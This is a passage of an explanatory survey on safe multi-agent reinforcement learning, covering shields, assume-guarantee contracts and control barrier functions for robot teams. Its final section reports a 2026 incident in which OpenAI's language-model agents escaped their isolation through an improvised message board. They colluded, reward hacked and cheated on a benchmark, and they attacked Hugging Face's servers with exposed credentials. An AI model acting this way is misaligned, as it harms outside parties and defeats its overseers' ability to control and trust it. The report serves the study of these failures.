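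Even without deliberate interference, random errors of the same size raised MACPO's cost to 129, though its reward then fell to 497. MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed at zero under the same errors. A team that met its budget in testing may therefore exceed it if a sensor is slightly faulty, and operators who monitor only task performance may not notice. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the safety cost that the agents' critic predicts with the actual cost, and training policies to tolerate small errors in several agents' observations at once.

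## Shields that block unsafe joint actions

A team that satisfies MACPO's safety constraints can still have accidents. A shield aims to prevent them altogether. It sits between the learned policies and the environment and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to breaking a formal safety rule. The agents still learn by trial and error, but if the shield's assumptions hold, they are guaranteed to follow the rule at every step from the start of training.

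### From a written rule to a shield

Designers supply a safety rule and a model of the environment, and an algorithm computes the shield from these without designers programming each decision.

The rule is a formula in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. "The robots never collide" becomes $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{collision}$, where $\mathsf{G}$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not". The algorithm translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that follows a run and tracks whether the rule still holds. The collision rule needs only two states, "no collision so far" and "violated". A rule such as "stay out of the doorway until the light turns green" needs a third, because the automaton must also record whether the light has turned green.

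The model lists the states that could follow each joint action. It can leave out rewards and exact probabilities, because the rule must hold whatever happens. Combining the model with the automaton produces a game in which the agents act as one player against the environment, which may choose any outcome the model allows. The agents lose if the automaton ever reaches "violated".

To solve the game, the algorithm starts with the set $W_0$ of all states in which nobody has broken the rule. It then repeatedly removes the states from which the agents can't be sure of staying in the set:

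$$W_{k+1}=\{x\in W_k:\ \mathrm{Post}(x,a)\subseteq W_k\ \text{for some joint action } a\}$$

Here $\mathrm{Post}(x,a)$ contains every state that could follow when the agents take joint action $a$ in state $x$. The removals eventually stop because the number of states is finite. In every state of the remaining set $W$, at least one joint action is certain to keep the agents in $W$, and the shield permits only such actions.

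Suppose a robot approaches another that has stopped. At each step it can change its speed by at most one, and it then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. If the robots are touching and the first has speed 2, it can slow only to 1 and will collide, so the first round removes this state. The second round removes the state with a gap of 2 cells and speed 3, because even braking leads to the state removed in the first round. The state with a gap of 3 and speed 3 remains, but the shield permits only braking from it. Keeping the same speed wouldn't cause a collision in that step, but would make one unavoidable in the next. The one-second driving planner from 2016 lacked this lookahead.

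### One shield for the team, or one for each region

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended shielding from single agents to teams. In its example, a blue agent and an orange agent stand in neighboring cells of a corridor, and each can move left, move right or stay. Three of the nine joint actions cause a collision. If blue stays and orange tries to move into its cell, the shield makes orange stay too and gives it a small penalty so that it learns not to try this. The shield intervenes only when a joint action is unsafe, and it changes as few agents' actions as possible.

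In tests of this central shield on four grid maps, two agents had to reach targets without colliding. After 1,000 training episodes, unshielded agents still collided occasionally on all four maps, while shielded agents never did. The shielded agents also earned more reward on three of the maps, perhaps because the shield removed actions that disrupt learning. Raising the collision penalty instead did not stop independent Q-learners from colliding, and on two maps it made them give up on reaching their targets, much as a larger penalty drives learners away from the best action in the climbing game.

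The computation needed for a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. On a map with 100 cells, two agents have 10,000 combinations of positions and four have 100 million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues couldn't compute a central shield for more than two agents on their maps.

Their alternative, factored shielding, divides the map into regions with a separate shield for each. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise stays where it is. In two tasks with four agents each, this prevented every collision over 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, the same learning algorithm caused about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other, although it also earned more reward in the second task. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) point out in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that the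 advantage over a single shield depends on few agents meeting in the same region. Both kinds of shield also have to receive the intended actions of several agents before any of them acts, so the agents need fast, reliable communication.

### The best action that local shields lose

If the agents can't communicate, each needs its own shield. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates a possible drawback of this with an example that has the same structure as the two cars at the junction. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe.

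| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 0** | safe | safe |
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | safe, highest reward | unsafe |

A central shield permits all three safe combinations. A purely local shield permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does. Choosing 1 fails this test for both agents, so the two local shields permit only (0,0) and the team can't take its best joint action, (1,0).

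If agent 2's shield guarantees that agent 2 always chooses 0, agent 1's shield can permit both 0 and 1, because (0,0) and (1,0) are both safe. This restores the best action without permitting (1,1). It still excludes (0,1), which is also safe, so the designer has to choose which agent to restrict to 0.

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already automated such choices. Their algorithm splits a finished central shield into local ones. In each state it picks one safe joint action, then tries adding individual actions one at a time, keeping each only if every combination it creates is safe. In the example, it could start from (0,0) and add action 1 for agent 1, since (1,0) is safe, then reject action 1 for agent 2, because that would allow (1,1). This gives agent 1 the right of way and keeps the best joint action,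 (1,0). If the algorithm considers agent 2 first, agent 2 gets the right of way and the team loses (1,0). The order is arbitrary and ignores reward.

The algorithm also checks that each local shield can compute its next internal state without access to the other agents' actions. For example, a central shield might depend on whether another agent opened a valve, but the agents can observe only whether water is flowing.

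On the same four maps, splitting the shield made little difference on average. With five actions per agent, the central shield permitted an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions in each state, and the local shields permitted 22.07. Both prevented every collision, and the agents earned similar rewards. But the local shields are stricter when the agents are close together, which is when coordination matters most. The method also needs a central shield to start from, so it doesn't avoid the exponential growth in computation.

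### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid the central shield by deciding on the promises first. Their main example is a line of cars, each of which must stay more than 0 and less than 200 meters behind the car in front. A collision stops both cars. A car in the middle can't have a purely local shield, because it can't prevent the car behind from hitting it, and after a collision it can no longer control its distance to the car ahead.

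The solution is to start with the last car. It has nobody behind it, so its shield can guarantee a safe distance without any assumptions. The shield of the car ahead can then rely on that guarantee, and so on up the line. This division of responsibility resembles the RSS rule that the rear car must keep its distance. Computer scientists call the method assume-guarantee reasoning because each component's guarantee assumes that the others keep theirs.

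Computing local shields is far faster than computing a central shield. For three cars, two of them learning agents, and a maximum distance of 200 meters, the central computation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. With the maximum distance reduced to 50 meters, it took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for the local shields. A local shield for the full 200 meters took 6.5 seconds to compute, and copies of it protected a line of ten cars. In a simulated chemical plant with ten production units, computing the local shields took less than a second.

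Shielding worsened performance in the ten-car test. The best unshielded policy scored 16,854 and the best shielded policies scored 26,435, where lower scores mean that the cars followed more closely. But the unshielded cars got their lower score by driving very close together and risking a crash. Brorholt and colleagues wrote the promises themselves, and describe finding suitable ones as an art.

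### Promises that depend on each other

Sometimes no agent's safety can be guaranteed before the others'. Suppose two robots carry a heavy shelf, and both will fall over if either lets go. Neither can be guaranteed to stay upright unless the other is.

Brorholt and colleagues require a fixed order so that two robots never rely on each other for safety. Mutual reliance would not ensure that either robot is safe. The statements "if robot 2 never falls, robot 1 never falls" and "if robot 1 never falls, robot 2 never falls" are both true even when both robots let go immediately, because both fall and so neither "if" condition is met.

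Adalat and colleagues instead check all the promises together. Their contract contains one temporal-logic promise for each agent, and the promises together must imply the team's safety rule. Each state $x$ in the check records the state of the environment and of every promise's automaton. The algorithm looks for a set $W$ that includes the starting state and contains no state with a broken promise. For each state in $W$, it must also find a non-empty list of actions $R^i$ for every agent such that

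$$\mathrm{Post}\big(x,(a^1,\dots,a^n)\big)\subseteq W\quad\text{for all } a^1\in R^1,\dots,a^n\in R^n$$

Each local shield then permits only the actions on its agent's list. The team starts in $W$, and any combination of permitted actions taken in $W$ keeps it there at the next step. By induction, the team never leaves $W$, so no agent breaks its promise and the safety rule always holds.

The argument is sound because it assumes only that both robots have kept their promises so far, and their next actions are then checked together. It doesn't rely on robot 2 always keeping its promise to prove that robot 1 will. In the shelf example, both robots start upright and each list contains only "hold", so both are still upright at the next step.

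A contract can be safe and still keep the team from earning much reward. Adalat and colleagues therefore certify a library of contracts before training. During training, a selection algorithm tries each contract for a block of episodes, then favors those with the highest recent team reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, so the safety proof applies to each episode separately. They prove that the team can attain the best safe reward if at least one contract in the library permits the best safe policy, but they don't prove that the selection algorithm and the learners will find that policy.

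Researchers compared 15 algorithmic variants in six simulated environments, with three runs of a million steps each. The variants included unshielded learners, learners with cost limits, and shielded central controllers. In a railway task, a foraging game and a line of cars, ordinary local shields could enforce the safety rule, and contracts brought the reward closer to that of a shielded central controller. In a warehouse, a routing puzzle and a game called Pressure Plate, ordinary local shields strict enough to enforce the rule left some agents with no permitted action.

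In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to the goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If it can't rely on the others to keep the doors open, it has to stay out of the doorways. The contract requires the other two to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner's shield can let it through.

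These results are good evidence that promises can recover useful joint actions, but weaker evidence that the method can find the right promises in a large system. The standard version of each environment had only two or three learning agents. For the line of cars, the search considered 12,001 possible contracts and certified 22. For Pressure Plate, it considered two and certified one. In each environment, at most two certified contracts included promises stricter than the safety rule. The check also covers the state of the whole environment, so the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

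### What the proof depends on

These proofs are all about a model, so they protect real agents only if the model includes everything that could happen. Melcer and colleagues went through several versions of their models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", even though their environments were small grids. The model must also be finite, which suits grids better than robots that move continuously. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, presents a method for learning a shield when designers have neither a model nor a safety rule. Any guarantee then depends on whether the agents have learned the shield correctly.

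A shield enforces only the rule it is given. A rule against collisions doesn't stop a robot from dropping a shelf on someone, and robots can obey it by never moving. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, tested a cautious shield that often kept robots in place. Three robots on a small, crowded grid chose at random among the permitted actions. They never collided, but all three reached their targets in less than 1% of runs.

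Adalat and colleagues assume that each agent can work out its permitted actions from what it has observed. But *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) explains that when agents observe different things, no algorithm can always determine whether suitable local shields exist. In the paper's example, two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, but only agent 1 can tell the states apart. The agents can meet this requirement if agent 2 commits to a single action and agent 1 adapts, but not if agent 1 commits, because agent 2 can't know whether to match it. The paper's method uses a logic solver to search for such arrangements, but it sometimes fails even when one exists.

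Yang and Yoshida varied how far the robots could observe. Their local shields store past observations and track every situation consistent with them. With a less cautious shield, the three robots again had no collisions. But when they could observe only one cell in each direction, 41.4% of runs reached a point where a shield couldn't guarantee that any action was safe. With two cells, this happened in 2.2% of runs. A real robot would still have to act even when no action was guaranteed to be safe. All of this assumes that the observations are correct. If an observed distance is off by one cell, the shield may permit a collision.

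Finally, every agent has to run its shield. If agent 2's shield fails in the example with choices 0 and 1, agent 1 may still choose 1, as the contract allows, and the team can end up at (1,1). The purely local shield would have kept agent 1 at 0, which is safe whatever agent 2 does. Promises therefore increase the reward by making each agent's safety depend on the others. They also can't cover a person or another company's robot that never agreed to them.

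### Rules in everyday language

Most people can't write temporal logic, but they can use SMALL, which accepts instructions in ordinary language, such as "avoid the lava". Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*. SMALL turns the instruction into a predicted cost and trains the agents to keep that cost low, rather than blocking actions as a shield does.

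In a preprint with the same title, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe how this works. One language model shortens the instruction, and another converts it and a text description of each agent's surroundings into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A third judges whether agent $i$ has broken the rule at step $t$, giving $v_t^i=1$ if so and 0 if not. The predicted cost is

$$\hat c_t^i=v_t^i\times\text{similarity}(\text{instruction},\text{surroundings})$$

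The agents then learn with a Lagrangian penalty, as in the previous section, but without access to the true cost.

In simulations with grids and robots, SMALL greatly reduced violations but didn't eliminate them, and it earned almost as much reward as methods with no safety penalty. Two ant-like robots on an easy course touched hazards an average of 5.82 times per episode. Without the model that judges violations, the average rose to 10.75. When the method used similarity alone as the cost, hazard contacts fell to 4.78, but the reward fell from 11.62 to 5.12 because the robots became too cautious.

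Wang and colleagues state that SMALL provides no formal safety guarantee. The language models may misjudge a violation, and even if every judgment were correct, the agents would only be trained to reduce the average cost of violations. A shield's designer can also write the formula for a rule incorrectly, but other people can check it before any agent acts on it, and the shield then enforces it at every step. A language model could draft the formula for people to check, which would make shields easier to use while keeping the guarantee.

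## Barrier functions that keep robots apart

The shields in the previous section work with a finite list of states, but a drone's position and speed vary continuously. For continuous motion, engineers can use a control barrier function, a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative where the system is safe and limits how fast the system may approach danger.

### The barrier condition and the filter

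For two robots, $h$ can be the distance between them minus a safety margin. At every moment the robots must choose actions that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. When the robots are far apart, $h$ may fall quickly. At the edge of the safe region, where $h=0$, it may not fall at all.

To see why this keeps the robots safe, multiply $h$ by $e^{\alpha t}$. The product changes at the rate $e^{\alpha t}(dh/dt+\alpha h)$, which is never negative if the condition holds, so the product never drops below its starting value. Dividing by $e^{\alpha t}$ gives

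$$h(t)\ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

Therefore, if $h$ starts at zero or above, it stays there. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general theorem, which allows other increasing functions of $h$ in place of $\alpha h$. Under the paper's definition, $h$ is a control barrier function only if every state has an available action that satisfies the condition.

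A safety filter applies the condition to a learned policy. The policy proposes an action $u_{\text{nom}}$, and the filter finds the closest action that satisfies the condition:

$$\min_{u}\ \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h$$

If the proposed action already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. For many robots, $dh/dt$ depends linearly on the action, so a computer can solve this problem quickly enough to run the filter while the robots move.

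### Two robots approaching head-on

Suppose two robots are driving straight at each other, are 2 meters farther apart than their safety margin, and can set their speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$ directly. Let $\alpha$ be 1 per second. Then $h=2$ and $dh/dt=-(v_1+v_2)$, so their closing speed may be at most 2 m/s. If their policies propose 1.8 and 0.6 m/s, a central filter reduces each speed by 0.2 m/s.

Like a central shield, a central filter needs both proposals before either robot moves. Dividing the limit equally lets each robot keep to 1 m/s without knowing the other's proposal. Robot 1 slows to 1 m/s and robot 2 continues at 0.6, so they approach each other at 1.6 m/s, although the limit allows 2. If both use their full share, the distance beyond the margin shrinks as $2e^{-t}$. It is 0.74 meters after one second and 0.10 after three, and it never reaches zero.

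Now suppose robot 2 ignores the rule and keeps driving at 1.5 m/s, while robot 1 follows its half of the rule, $v_1\le h/2$. If robot 1 drives as fast as this allows,

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=-\frac h2-1.5,\qquad h(t)=5e^{-t/2}-3$$

The robots breach the margin after about one second. Robot 1's half of the rule then makes it reverse, but too slowly. If the margin is 1 meter, they collide after 1.8 seconds.

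Robot 1 could instead take full responsibility by subtracting robot 2's speed from the limit, so that $v_1\le h-1.5$. It would start at 0.5 m/s, stop when $h$ reached 1.5 meters, and then back away at up to 1.5 m/s. This requires clear space behind it and an accurate measurement of robot 2's speed. A group also becomes very cautious if its robots treat every neighbor as uncooperative, but a robot that expects an uncontrolled obstacle to cooperate can crash, as Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) point out in *GCBF+*.

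### How safe robots get stuck

If both robots follow the rule but each one's goal lies directly behind the other, they slow down and end up face to face just outside the margin. In this deadlock, they never collide, but neither reaches its goal.

One robot could move aside, but the filter makes only the smallest safe change to the current action. Both policies propose driving straight ahead, so the smallest safe change is to slow down. If the robots were slightly offset sideways, they might pass each other in an open space, but not in a narrow aisle. The filter causes this deadlock even if both policies are good at reaching goals, whereas the deadlock among the robots pushing a package came from a shared penalty in training.

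A smaller $\alpha$ makes the robots more cautious. With $\alpha=0.1$, the two robots could approach each other at no more than 0.2 m/s. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, hand-designed filters with $\alpha=0.1$ kept robots about as safe as the best learned method, but few robots reached their goals. With $\alpha=1$, collisions increased because the filter required more than the motors could deliver.

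### Weak brakes and late information

The two robots above could change speed instantly. Suppose instead that each can brake at only 0.25 m/s². From a closing speed of 2 m/s they need 4 meters to stop, twice the distance they have. The simple rule allowed that speed, so $h$ has to take braking into account. If $d$ is the distance beyond the margin, $v$ the closing speed and $u_{\max}$ each robot's maximum braking, one suitable choice is

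$$h=\sqrt{4u_{\max}d}-v$$

This function is zero when the robots can only just stop in time. In the example, it limits the closing speed to 1.4 m/s. Zhang and colleagues tested it with a rule that a robot brakes as hard as possible whenever the filter has no solution. Nearly all the robots stayed safe, but many failed to reach their goals. The design has a safety proof in continuous time, and the researchers suspect that the simulator's discrete time steps caused the few collisions.

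The filter can also lack a solution when a robot has several neighbors. If neighbors approach from both sides, one condition may require the robot to move right while the other requires it to move left. The robot then has no safe action, even though each pair of robots has a valid barrier function. Garg and colleagues list this problem as an open question, along with how to guarantee a solution under motor limits.

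Delay causes another error. Suppose the two robots start from rest and can change speed instantly, but each acts on a distance measurement that is half a second old. They travel at full speed for the first half second, when they should already be slowing down, and end up about 8 cm inside the margin. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, they would stay outside it. A designer can reduce $\alpha$ to allow for a known delay, but lost or false messages are harder to plan for. Garg and colleagues describe verifying that learned controllers can cope with such problems as an open challenge.

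### Learning the barrier function

Designing $h$ by hand is difficult for drones and other machines with complicated dynamics, so researchers train neural networks to represent it. A typical training loss adds up three penalties:

$$\sum_{\text{unsafe}}[\gamma+h]_+ +\sum_{\text{safe}}[\gamma-h]_+ +\sum_{\text{all}}\Big[\gamma-\frac{dh}{dt}-\alpha h\Big]_+$$

Here $[z]_+$ is $z$ if positive and zero otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small margin. The first two terms make $h$ negative in unsafe states and positive in safe ones, and the third enforces the barrier condition. A second network learns the policy at the same time. A loss of zero means the conditions hold for the sampled states, though they may fail between samples.

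In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021), Qin, Zhang and colleagues were the first to train barrier functions and policies together for many agents without a central controller. They describe the barrier conditions as a contract among agents that keeps the whole group safe if every agent follows it. Their network reduces the observed neighbors to a fixed-length vector, so it can handle any number of neighbors in any order.

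Qin and colleagues trained the networks with 8 simulated drones and tested them with 1,024. The drones were at a safe distance 99.56% of the time in a maze and 99.46% of the time in a tunnel. These figures include a correction during flight that adjusts any action that breaks the learned condition. Without it, the figures were 97.41% and 97.27%. A rate of 99.56% means that, on average, about four or five of the 1,024 drones were too close to another at any given moment. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee complete safety, mainly because the conditions may fail in situations that were not in the training data.

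### One network for a thousand robots

GCBF+ represents the group as a graph that links each robot to the robots and obstacles within its sensing range. Every robot runs a copy of the same neural network on its own part of the graph. The network gives each neighbor a weight that falls to zero at the edge of the sensing range, so the barrier function $h$ doesn't jump when a neighbor enters or leaves.

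Zhang and colleagues prove that a single function of this kind can guarantee the safety of a group of any size. The function must satisfy the barrier condition in every possible neighborhood, every robot must act accordingly, and the group must start in the region that the function marks as safe. The theorem shows why a barrier function from a small group could work in a large one, but it doesn't establish that a trained function meets the barrier condition in every neighborhood.

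The training also accounts for motor limits. A state counts as safe only if the current policy avoids collisions for a set number of future time steps, which is 32 in most of the test environments. This excludes states in which robots are moving too fast to stop. When the researchers looked only four steps ahead, safety dropped. The original version of the method, *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), ignored motor limits. In complex environments, fewer than 10% of its robots reached their goals safely, compared with over 55% for GCBF+.

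GCBF+ also trained with 8 robots and ran with up to 1,024. More than 80% of the robots avoided collisions for an entire test, even in groups of over 1,000. This figure can't be compared directly with Qin and colleagues' percentages, which measure time spent at a safe distance and so barely change when a robot collides briefly. In the GCBF+ test, a single collision counts as a failure for that robot. The test also added robots without enlarging the area. In larger areas with 128 obstacles, over 98% of 1,024 robots reached their goals safely.

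As crowding increased, fewer GCBF+ robots reached their goals, which the researchers attribute to deadlocks. With a reinforcement-learning method that penalized collisions, nearly all the robots arrived, but more of them collided than with GCBF+.

GCBF+ is also one of the few methods here with tests on real robots. Up to eight small Crazyflie drones swapped places without colliding, and six did so in all 32 trials. All six also succeeded in eight trials with large obstacles. Drones also avoided an obstacle that a person moved unpredictably, and landed on moving ground robots. A laptop calculated the drones' movements. The obstacle sensor readings were simulated from the drones' known positions, so the tests didn't cover errors from a real sensor.

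Thirty-two trials without a collision are encouraging, but a system with a 9% chance of collision per trial would still complete 32 trials without one about one time in twenty. More collision-free trials would be evidence of a lower collision rate, but they could not prove that collisions are impossible.

### Reinforcement learning without a model

The filter requires a prediction of how an action will change $h$, and GCBF+ also requires a controller that already steers toward the goal. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) introduced DGPPO, which removes both requirements. It learns from simulated experience without the equations of motion.

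The method obtains a barrier function from the robots' current policy. Much as Li and Azizan's method does, it values each state by the smallest safety margin still to come, in this case if the robots keep following that policy. This value never falls as the robots move. For example, if the policy would bring two robots to a stop 0.5 meters outside their margin, the value is 0.5 until they stop. The paper proves that this value satisfies the barrier condition in discrete time.

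The policy then learns to complete its task, and when it breaks the barrier condition, training also adjusts it to reduce the violation. DGPPO counts only violations in this adjustment, so a large margin in one state can't compensate for a violation in another, as it could if the method averaged the condition over all states. The paper reports safety rates near 100% across three simulators with the same training settings. The proof applies to the exact future margin of a fixed policy, but the network learns an estimate for a policy that keeps changing. The estimate will also be too optimistic if the simulator's floor has more grip than the real one.

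### A claim of zero violations

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a learned safety correction to a policy trained with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent algorithm. They first trained the policy to spread agents across landmarks, then froze it and trained a graph network to imitate a safety filter.

The abstract says the method consistently achieves zero violations, but the results show otherwise:

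| Method | Violation rate | Landmarks reached |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 31.18% | 84.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 8.41% | 80.9% |
| MACPO | 2.26% | 72.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | 3.29% | 82.9% |

The new method is a good compromise because it reached far more landmarks than MACPO with only slightly more violations. But it enforces the barrier condition only through a penalty during training, so it doesn't guarantee zero violations. It's also unclear what the violation rate measures. The paper defines it as one minus the share of landmarks reached, which would give 17.1% for the new method instead of the reported 3.29%. The researchers acknowledge that the method can cause deadlocks in narrow passages.

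### A fixed controller under a learned planner

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) relies on a non-learned controller for safety. A learned planner gives each robot a nearby target every eight time steps, and the controller moves the robot towards it.

The controller adds a variable $\mu$ for the remaining safety margin and requires $h=\mu$. The states that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. The controller removes any part of the proposed motion that would leave this surface. The closer $\mu$ gets to zero, the more slowly it can shrink, like $h$ under the barrier condition. The controller calculates the safe action with a direct formula instead of solving an optimization problem at each step, which reduced estimated training time from 137 hours to 9.4 hours.

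The paper proves that robots with this controller never collide if they move in continuous time, start safely and know their neighbors' positions and speeds. A safe action within the motor limits must also exist, and a robot moving in two dimensions can be at the limit of at most two constraints at once. The braking distance for two robots assumes that both can brake. If only one does, they need twice the distance.

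In six simulated environments, between 98.58% and 99.87% of robots stayed safe throughout. Guo and colleagues give four reasons for the failures: the simulator moves in discrete steps, each robot considers only its three nearest neighbors and obstacles, too many constraints can apply at once, and robots can misjudge their neighbors' movements. The tests broke the proof's assumptions, so the failures do not necessarily mean the proof is wrong. The planner was trained with three robots, and safety stayed close to 100% with up to 21 robots or obstacles.

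The planner also reduced the number of robots that got stuck. In one drone task, the safety controller alone kept 99.57% of drones safe, but only 42.87% reached their goals safely. With the planner, 93.67% did. In a task where each ground robot had its own fixed goal, the planner raised this share only from 70.97% to 71.93%.

Guo and colleagues also argue that a fixed controller gives the planner a stationary learning problem. This is true for a central learner that chooses all the targets, but an individual robot's learning problem is still non-stationary because the other robots' planners change as they learn.

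### What it takes to verify a learned barrier

To verify a learned barrier function, a checker must show that $h$ is negative in every unsafe state and that the policy satisfies the barrier condition in every state where $h$ is non-negative. The safety theorem then applies to the learned function just as it does to a hand-designed one. As with a shield, the result holds only for the modeled robots and sensors.

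The computation needed to check $h$ grows quickly with the number of robots. Describing one neighbor's relative position and velocity in two dimensions takes four numbers. Testing 100 values of each means checking 100 million combinations, and every additional neighbor multiplies this by 100 million. Even then, the check requires a bound on how much $h$ can change between the tested points. Formal tools check whole regions instead of individual points, but verifying a neural network is NP-complete, so the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

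Garg and colleagues reported in 2023 that formal verification was generally impractical for networks with more than a few hundred neurons, and that existing tools couldn't handle graph networks. The barrier network in GCBF+ has about 1,800 neurons in its hidden layers. Checking robots in pairs takes much less computation, but it can miss conflicts among three or more, such as when a robot is caught between two neighbors.

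A statistical guarantee is easier to obtain. Qin and colleagues bound the probability that a new run will break the barrier conditions, and the bound tightens as the number of training runs grows. It requires new runs to resemble those used in training, which is hard to ensure because changing the policy also changes where the robots go. They therefore collect new data after each update until the policy settles, but leave a full analysis of this process to future work.

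## OpenAI's isolated agents that began to work together

The safety methods in the last three sections all require designers to know which agents can affect one another. OpenAI was wrong about this in 2026, when it ran tens of thousands of language-model agents on separate virtual computers, intending each to work alone. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

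### From a note in May to an attack in July

On May 12, during a reinforcement learning run, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach and guessed that an agent elsewhere might have it. It left the first message in a service that OpenAI's agents shared for installing software: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents were leaving notes too. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the service became an unintended message board, where agents also shared ways to get past their isolation.

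OpenAI had several chances to notice that its agents were communicating. One team saw an agent using the board in late May. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to a test whose agents were using the board, but decided the test could continue. Heavy agent activity crashed the service on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board, but the leaders handling the outage hadn't understood that agents were communicating. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

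The tests came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The message board was back the next day, after one agent concluded that its task was impossible and found a new way to leave messages asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed online. By the following afternoon, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of these servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. Agents also broke into OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI began stopping the tests only after another alert on July 19.

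The investigators disagree somewhat about the agents' motive. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym scored their work. Hugging Face thought they wanted the solutions, as *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes. OpenAI found that most agents had already obtained the correct string by cheating, but believed the test would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have raised their scores.

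### How the agents divided the work

An agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the one that had started the board and began giving out assignments. METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Some agents specialized in finding credentials or testing attacks, while others coordinated.

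The agents also developed conventions, such as "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal. They set up personal mailboxes, and after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense alone. METR suggests this is because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hanabi agents also understood their own copies far better than they understood unfamiliar agents, so this case is weak evidence about how well agents from different developers would coordinate.

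Some agents put the group's aims ahead of their own tasks. They volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chance of passing, sometimes after other agents pressured them. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." OpenAI describes another agent that had decided not to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorization.

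The agents also interfered with each other. One group complained that another agent was blocking its queue and ignoring requests to pause. One agent found its code overwritten despite a "HOLD". Another gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then proceeded when nobody replied. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the agents colluded as a group but often miscoordinated with each other.

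Some agents refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it complied. But METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. It searched about 1,300 transcripts and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

### OpenAI's account of the causes

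OpenAI blames reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It looked for the origins of these behaviors by using AI monitors to search the reasoning its models had written during training.

In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly tried to find hidden files and probe the surrounding systems. Some of these attempts earned reward. For example, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high reward, which made similar behavior more likely in the future.

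OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant during the run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behavior began as a side effect of intended multi-agent training, in which a model can delegate parts of a task to other agents and exchange information with them. On this explanation, the model learned that working with other agents is useful and tried to do it even where OpenAI had provided no means of doing so, and training then reinforced the behavior.

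The rise in serious communication was observed, but its origin in multi-agent training is inferred. Testing the inference would require training a similar model without the multi-agent tasks and comparing the two, and OpenAI reports no such experiment. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence for it in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, which recreated parts of the incident with publicly available models and simulated peers. The models seldom asked other agents for help, but did so much more often when their instructions said they had been trained to collaborate. The researchers acknowledge that an instruction is only a rough substitute for training.

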